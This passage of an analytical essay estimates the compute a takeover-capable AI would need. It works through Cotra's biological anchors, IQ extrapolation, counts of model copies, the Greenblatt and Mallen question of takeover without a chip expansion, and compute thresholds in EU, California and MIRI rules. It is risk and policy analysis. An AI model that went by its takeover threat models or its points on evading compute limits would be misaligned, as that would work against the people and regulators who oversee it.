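Running a brain-sized model also takes much less compute than training one. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated the training compute for a "transformative" model, whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A model that could overpower governments would presumably be transformative, though a transformative model needn't be dangerous.

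Cotra's main estimates are the product of three numbers: the operations the model performs per second of experience, the seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change improved the model (the horizon), and the number of times the model needs that feedback. The horizon was the largest uncertainty. A model guessing the next word gets feedback in about a second, but it may take years to learn whether a business decision was right. The table shows Cotra's weights, with medians from a summary by Epoch AI.

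| What sets the requirement | Median training compute with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation up to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| A brain-sized network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| A brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| A brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
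| All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra combined these with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithms, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. That now looks too late, mostly because algorithms improved faster than Cotra expected. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, based largely on one study of image recognition, but they became about 3 times as efficient. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold. When John Crox put the newer growth rates into a later version of the model, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

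Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. After five years in which algorithms became three times as efficient each year, that is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. AI has passed the lowest estimate on Cotra's list but has not yet had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's. The next estimate, 10^32, is about a thousand times higher than Grok 4's total. If growth continues at 10.7-fold a year, AI would reach it in 2028 and the most heavily weighted estimate, 3 × 10^34, around the end of 2030. Cotra's framework has held up better than its headline date, but it still allows almost any answer between 10^29 and 10^41.

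### Extrapolating beyond the best humans

Another way to estimate the compute is to start with AI that matches the best people and work out how much better it would have to become. Someone 100 IQ points ahead of an opponent could probably find many tasks that they can do and the opponent can't, and try to make the outcome of the conflict depend on those. If 100 points are enough, and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 25 to 100 points, the AI would need 10 to 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that matches the best people.

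| IQ points per tenfold increase | Extra effective compute for 100 points | Time at tenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 times | 1 year |
| 50 | 100 times | 2 years |
| 25 | 10,000 times | 4 years |
| 18 | about 360,000 times | 5.6 years |

The last row converts Redwood Research's estimate of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. Models' scores on unpublished IQ questions have risen at a similar rate. The more direct evidence therefore suggests that a dangerous system would need more compute than the usual range.

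Redwood Research also describes what a millionfold increase might produce after AI had fully automated AI research. A developer might go from 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed to 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, each about six standard deviations better than the best human in its field. Redwood Research expects that such a system would outcompete the whole world at cognitive work and that existing methods probably couldn't control it. People might just barely keep control of a system with far fewer and slower copies, each four standard deviations better than the best human. The danger therefore depends heavily on the number and speed of the copies, as well as on their intelligence.

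The weakest part of this method is the assumption that 100 points would be enough. Very clever people don't usually rule countries, and an AI would still need money, machines or human allies. But millions of well-coordinated copies might need no lead in individual intelligence. The method also gives only a ratio, and nobody knows how much compute it would take to train the first model that matches the best people at everything. If it took 10^28 FLOP, a dangerous model would take 10^29 to 10^32 FLOP with the same algorithms.

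### Counting copies

We can make the estimate more concrete by asking what hardware could run enough copies of a model to match a large organisation. A simple network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter each time it runs, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. At 50 tokens a second, which is within the range GPT-5 would have needed to keep pace with a software engineer, one copy needs about 10^13 FLOP/s.

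The next table applies this to the numbers of copies calculated earlier for expert-level models working at human speed. It assumes chips run at a tenth of their peak speed, since they often spend much of their time moving data when generating text.

| Goal | Returns exponent for copies | Copies | FLOP/s | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match 10,000 experts | 0.9 | 1,300 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 130 |
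| Match 10,000 experts | 0.5 | 400,000 | 4 × 10^18 | 40,000 |
| Do their ten years' work in one | 0.9 | 17,000 | 1.7 × 10^17 | 1,700 |
| Do their ten years' work in one | 0.5 | 40 million | 4 × 10^20 | 4 million |

The assumed exponent alone changes the answer about 300-fold for the first goal and more than 2,000-fold for the second. If expert-level work takes a model with a trillion active parameters instead of 100 billion, every figure for FLOP/s and chips rises tenfold. An AI that matches 10,000 experts might still not be able to defeat a government, which employs far more people and has an army.

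A developer that can train such a model usually has the hardware to run many copies. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That speed could run about 6 million copies, although the memory each copy needs for its current task could lower the number considerably. The exponent matters more to someone who steals a finished model. With nearly linear returns, a thief with 130 chips could match a large organisation, but with an exponent of 0.5, the thief would need a major data centre.

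### Arguments for very low and very high requirements

The best argument for a low requirement is that a person seems to need little computation. If a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs about 10^24 operations in its first 32 years, roughly a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. If someone found a learning method as good as the brain's, a small company might be able to train a human-level system.

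But evolution had already shaped the brain before that learning began, and we don't know how to copy the result. Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by thousands partly because human technology is often less efficient than nature. Cotra also argued that if very small training runs were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model and profited from it. That is a reasonable argument about known algorithms but weak evidence about undiscovered ones. Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's estimates because he expected a new approach to make them irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, no shift that large has happened yet.

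If brains need 10^21 FLOP/s, a dangerous system would need a very large amount of compute. Matching one person would take a million H100s, which draw about 700 megawatts, and matching 10,000 people would take more electricity than the world generates. However, AI companies already serve many users at once with hardware equivalent to about a million H100s, and their models match experts on a growing number of tasks. Each copy must therefore use a tiny fraction of 10^21 FLOP/s. A stronger argument for a high requirement is that the abilities current models lack, such as learning on the job for months, need much larger models, or that extra copies soon stop helping.

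### Could it happen without a vast expansion of compute?

Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether a leading developer could build takeover-capable AI before AI itself had raised chip production more than tenfold above its existing trend. Answering this doesn't require an exact FLOP figure.

An expansion that large would be hard to miss. The developer might have to sell AI labour to ASML, the Dutch company that makes essential machines for chip factories. Governments would see how powerful the AI was, new factories would take years to build, and the Netherlands would gain influence over what happened next. Without the expansion, the last steps towards a dangerous system could take place inside one company.

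If AI that clearly outperforms top experts arrives before 2040, Greenblatt thinks there is about a 75% chance that a developer could skip the expansion, and about a 60% chance that one will. An explosive software loop is only one way this could happen. Ordinary progress might be fast enough, or AI might speed up research once without starting a loop. Someone might discover a much better algorithm, or rivals might be so far behind that the leader could take its time. The leader could also buy more chips from existing factories. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI chips took up only about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the main manufacturer, so AI chip production could have doubled a few times without new factories.

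One reader thought these odds were too high. The reader argued that AI has progressed by scaling up chips, spending and algorithms together, and that chip production has always been the slow part, so past trends already reflect that limit. The reader questioned why algorithms would suddenly account for most of the progress just as AI becomes able to take over. Greenblatt's answer depends on how much research slows down when chips are scarce. He guesses, based partly on polling colleagues, that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. If so, enough AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, but nobody has run the experiments that could settle how large the slowdown would be.

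Even on Greenblatt's view, a dangerous system could use enormous amounts of compute, because chip production is growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. It expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

### Why any fixed figure goes out of date

The compute needed for a dangerous system will probably be lower next year than it is today. Estimates of how quickly the training compute for a given capability falls vary widely. The usual estimate is a factor of 3 a year, but MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60, based on the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025. The table shows how long it would take at each rate for the compute a capability requires to fall from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24.

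| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, text prediction | 1.5 times | 11 years |
| Long-run average, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, from combined benchmarks | 6 times | 2.6 years |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16 times | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, higher figure | 60 times | 1.1 years |

Part of the disagreement is about what the compute figure measures. MIRI's figure is for matching a capability that someone has already reached. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one that the first developers didn't have. The small model's training compute then excludes most of the computation behind its abilities. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, and notes that relaxing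 some statistical assumptions could change estimates almost tenfold.

If catching up depends on a large model that already exists, a limit that prevents anyone from training that model would also slow the followers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to expect slower progress under a strict limit. Most of the efficiency gains it could account for came from the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and the 2022 finding about how to balance model size and data. Both changes help more as models get larger. The other innovations it tested improved training efficiency less than tenfold in total. Developers limited to small models would therefore have gained much less from a decade of research than the leading companies did.

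Extra run-time compute also weakens a limit on training compute. In the comparisons described earlier, models with a tenth of the training compute reached the same score by using about 14 times as many tokens, within a limited range. Running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues use a more cautious fourfold fall a year in the underlying cost. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

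Capabilities then spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that leading performance becomes available on consumer hardware within about a year. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

But the level of capability that counts as dangerous can also change. If defenders use the newest models to fix their software, last year's hacking ability does less damage. Epoch AI's polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of Americans who had experienced a cyber incident, though a poll would miss a rare catastrophe. Defence against biological weapons may be much slower, because people can't update their immune systems the way they update software, so falling costs are more worrying for that kind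 of harm.

### Compute limits in law

Two laws already use training compute to decide which models need extra attention, and MIRI has proposed a much stricter international agreement.

| Rule | Training compute | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk", and the developer must assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model |
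| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | The developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents, with more duties if its revenue exceeds $500 million |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model | A ban |

The EU uses compute as a rough sign that a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Neither the EU nor California claims that models become dangerous at exactly these thresholds. Regulators can estimate compute before training ends, when they can't yet test the finished model's abilities. The European Commission can change its threshold as technology improves and can extend the same rules to models below it. California requires a yearly review of its definitions, and SB 53 states that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks.

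MIRI believes that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that nobody knows how much compute is needed to build it. Its draft therefore limits training runs to far less compute than the largest existing ones used. It would also restrict research into more efficient training, because otherwise the limit would soon stop working. Every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would be monitored.

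Grok 4's training compute was 5 times California's threshold, 50 times the EU's and 500 times MIRI's limit. At 40% of peak speed, Colossus 2 could reach California's threshold (10^26 operations) in about two days and MIRI's limit (10^24) in half an hour, while 16 H100s would need about five years to reach MIRI's limit. MIRI's rule on clusters would therefore make it hard to break the training limit in secret.

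Limiting compute would also slow the fall in how much compute a dangerous system needs. Greenblatt guesses that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly, so a hundredfold efficiency gain that now takes about four years would take about ten. A ban on algorithm research would be harder to enforce than a limit on compute, because a new algorithm can fit in an email.

A general compute limit can completely miss models that could help cause mass harm, because a specialised model might need far less training compute. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

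### How returns affect a threshold

How well a compute limit separates dangerous models from safe ones depends on how fast capability grows with training compute. Suppose that algorithms stay the same and that capability is proportional to training compute raised to a power, the returns exponent.

| Returns exponent | Capability at a tenth of the limit, compared with a model at the limit | Extra compute needed to double capability |
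|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 71% | about 100 times |
| 0.5 | 32% | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 13% | 2.2 times |
| 1.5 | 3% | 1.6 times |

When returns to compute are strongly sublinear, a model well below the compute limit is nearly as capable as one at the limit, so the limit is rather arbitrary. It is also almost impossible to set correctly, because regulators who misjudge the dangerous level of capability by a factor of two misjudge the compute needed to reach it by a factor of 100. But a limit would still be very good at preventing a large jump in capability, because the jump would take so much more compute.

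With an exponent near or above 1, a compute limit separates models much more clearly, and a small error in estimating capability causes only a small error in estimating compute. But developers are also more tempted to break the limit, since they gain a lot by secretly doubling their compute. The limit may also go out of date faster, because they can gain just as much by doubling the efficiency of their algorithms.

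The EU's and California's thresholds don't depend on how many copies of a model a developer runs. If copies scale with an exponent of 0.5, that omission matters less for small groups, because they would need tens of thousands of chips to match a large organisation, and regulators can find data centres of that size from satellite images and building permits. If copies scale almost linearly, regulators would have to watch clusters of about a hundred chips. MIRI's 16-chip limit is cautious even in that case. Sixteen H100s could run about 160 copies of the model described above, which would do the work of about 13 individual experts with an exponent of 0.5 and about 96 with an exponent of 0.9.
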